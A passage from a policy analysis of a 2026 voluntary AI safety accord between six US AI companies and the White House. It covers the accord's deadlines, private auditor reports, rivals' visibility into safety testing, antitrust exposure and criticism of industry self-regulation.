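The accord has better deadlines and outside checks than the 2023 pledges, but it is weaker on public reporting. That matters because a missing model report was one of the few breaches of the 2023 pledges that outsiders could easily notice. Five of the six signatories, all except xAI, had promised such reports in 2023.

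Basu summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." The accord set no limit on pace, which probably explains why all six companies could sign it. Less than three weeks before he signed alongside Amodei, Huang had publicly opposed slowing down.

### What a rival could learn from it

By early January, each company should be able to see whether its rivals have published a roadmap. It will probably also know whether they have hired auditors, since companies that have done so have good reason to announce it. The 2023 pledges gave companies less information about their rivals than this.

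A lab deciding whether to spend three months testing a model needs to know whether its rivals are testing theirs as carefully. An auditor could find out, but under the reported terms it shares its findings only with the company that hired it. The accord therefore makes it easier to spot a company with no safety system but does little to expose one with a weak system.

Delay makes this worse, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. If a lab cuts its tests in January and its auditor reports in August, the lab may have released two more models before even its own directors find out. As in the repeated game, the longer a breach stays hidden, the more a lab gains by cheating.

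The companies could improve this with little effort. Each auditor could publish a one-page statement before a major launch, listing which controls it examined, how long it spent and whether they worked. Rivals would learn whether the safety work was finished, but little about the model. The signatories could also compare audit results at the regular meetings they have promised to hold, much as the chief executives of nuclear utilities hear one another's grades. They do not appear to have promised to share those results.

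The government may know more about a lab than its rivals do. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on 9 September to publish a separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier AI systems. The framework supports an executive order of 2 June, and the letter describes it as a confidential process that gives the government priority access. Officials could use such a process to catch a careless lab, but the lab's rivals would not see the results and so could not base their decisions on them.

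The accord also offers no reassurance about foreign competitors. All six signatories are American, and The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed working with Beijing on AI safety. Amodei welcomed one exception, the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline might help after an accident, but Anthropic could not use it to learn whether Chinese labs had tested their next models.

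### Antitrust law

AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360. Neither webindia123 nor Mascellino reports any clause about antitrust law in the accord, and nothing in the accounts suggests that the companies got an exemption by signing. Trump's signature would not protect them from antitrust law, just as the White House's approval could not protect the companies that signed in 2023.

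These accounts describe only one agreement among the signatories, which is to meet regularly and develop standards. Felstead's analysis suggests that this carries much less risk than a joint pause, as long as the companies do not use the meetings to discuss release dates or decide which products to withhold.

Four of the six signatories are the defendants in the lawsuit filed 11 days before the signing. The plaintiffs might cite the meetings as further evidence of coordination. But the accord may help the defendants more, because the companies' written joint promises apparently include none about speed.

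### Voluntary promises and large companies

The obvious criticism of the accord is that the companies can still do as they like. Basu wrote that it made industry self-regulation Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. At the unveiling, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

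Amodei and Zuckerberg both replied that the accord was "a start". The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law, and that they would carry them out whether or not they were required to. By November, Amodei was asking for legislation that went further. But David Sacks, Trump's adviser, presented the accord as proof that the companies were already "accepting responsibility" for safety. If the rest of the administration agrees with him, the accord could make a law less likely by giving officials a reason to say the problem is under control.

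Another criticism is that the accord favours the largest companies. In *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, Chen (2026) argues that Amodei's call for a slowdown let the biggest labs present themselves as the natural choice to write safety rules, and that they can absorb the costs of those rules more easily than smaller competitors can. Chen also reports that 26 state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to pass AI safety laws that do not shield the leading companies from competition.

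This criticism is fairly weak for now, because the accord imposes costs only on the companies that signed it. A start-up that doesn't sign avoids paying for an auditor. Start-ups could be hurt later if Congress turned the six companies' own standards into law for everyone. Google could easily meet a requirement for an independent board committee, for instance, but a start-up whose three directors are all founders or investors would find it difficult. Congress could avoid much of this problem by writing the standards itself and exempting companies whose models are not dangerous.

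### What the deadlines will leave unanswered

As of the first week of December, nobody could tell whether the accord had changed any company's behavior, because none of its deadlines had passed. The deadlines may well produce visible results, as the Seoul deadline did when several companies published safety frameworks just before it. By February, outsiders should know which companies have named an auditor and published a roadmap, and they may also know whether the six companies have adopted common standards.

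The harder test will come when an auditor finds a problem in a model its developer wants to launch. The developer might delay the launch to fix it, or launch anyway and promise the board a fix later. Unless the reporting rules change, outsiders may never learn which it chose.
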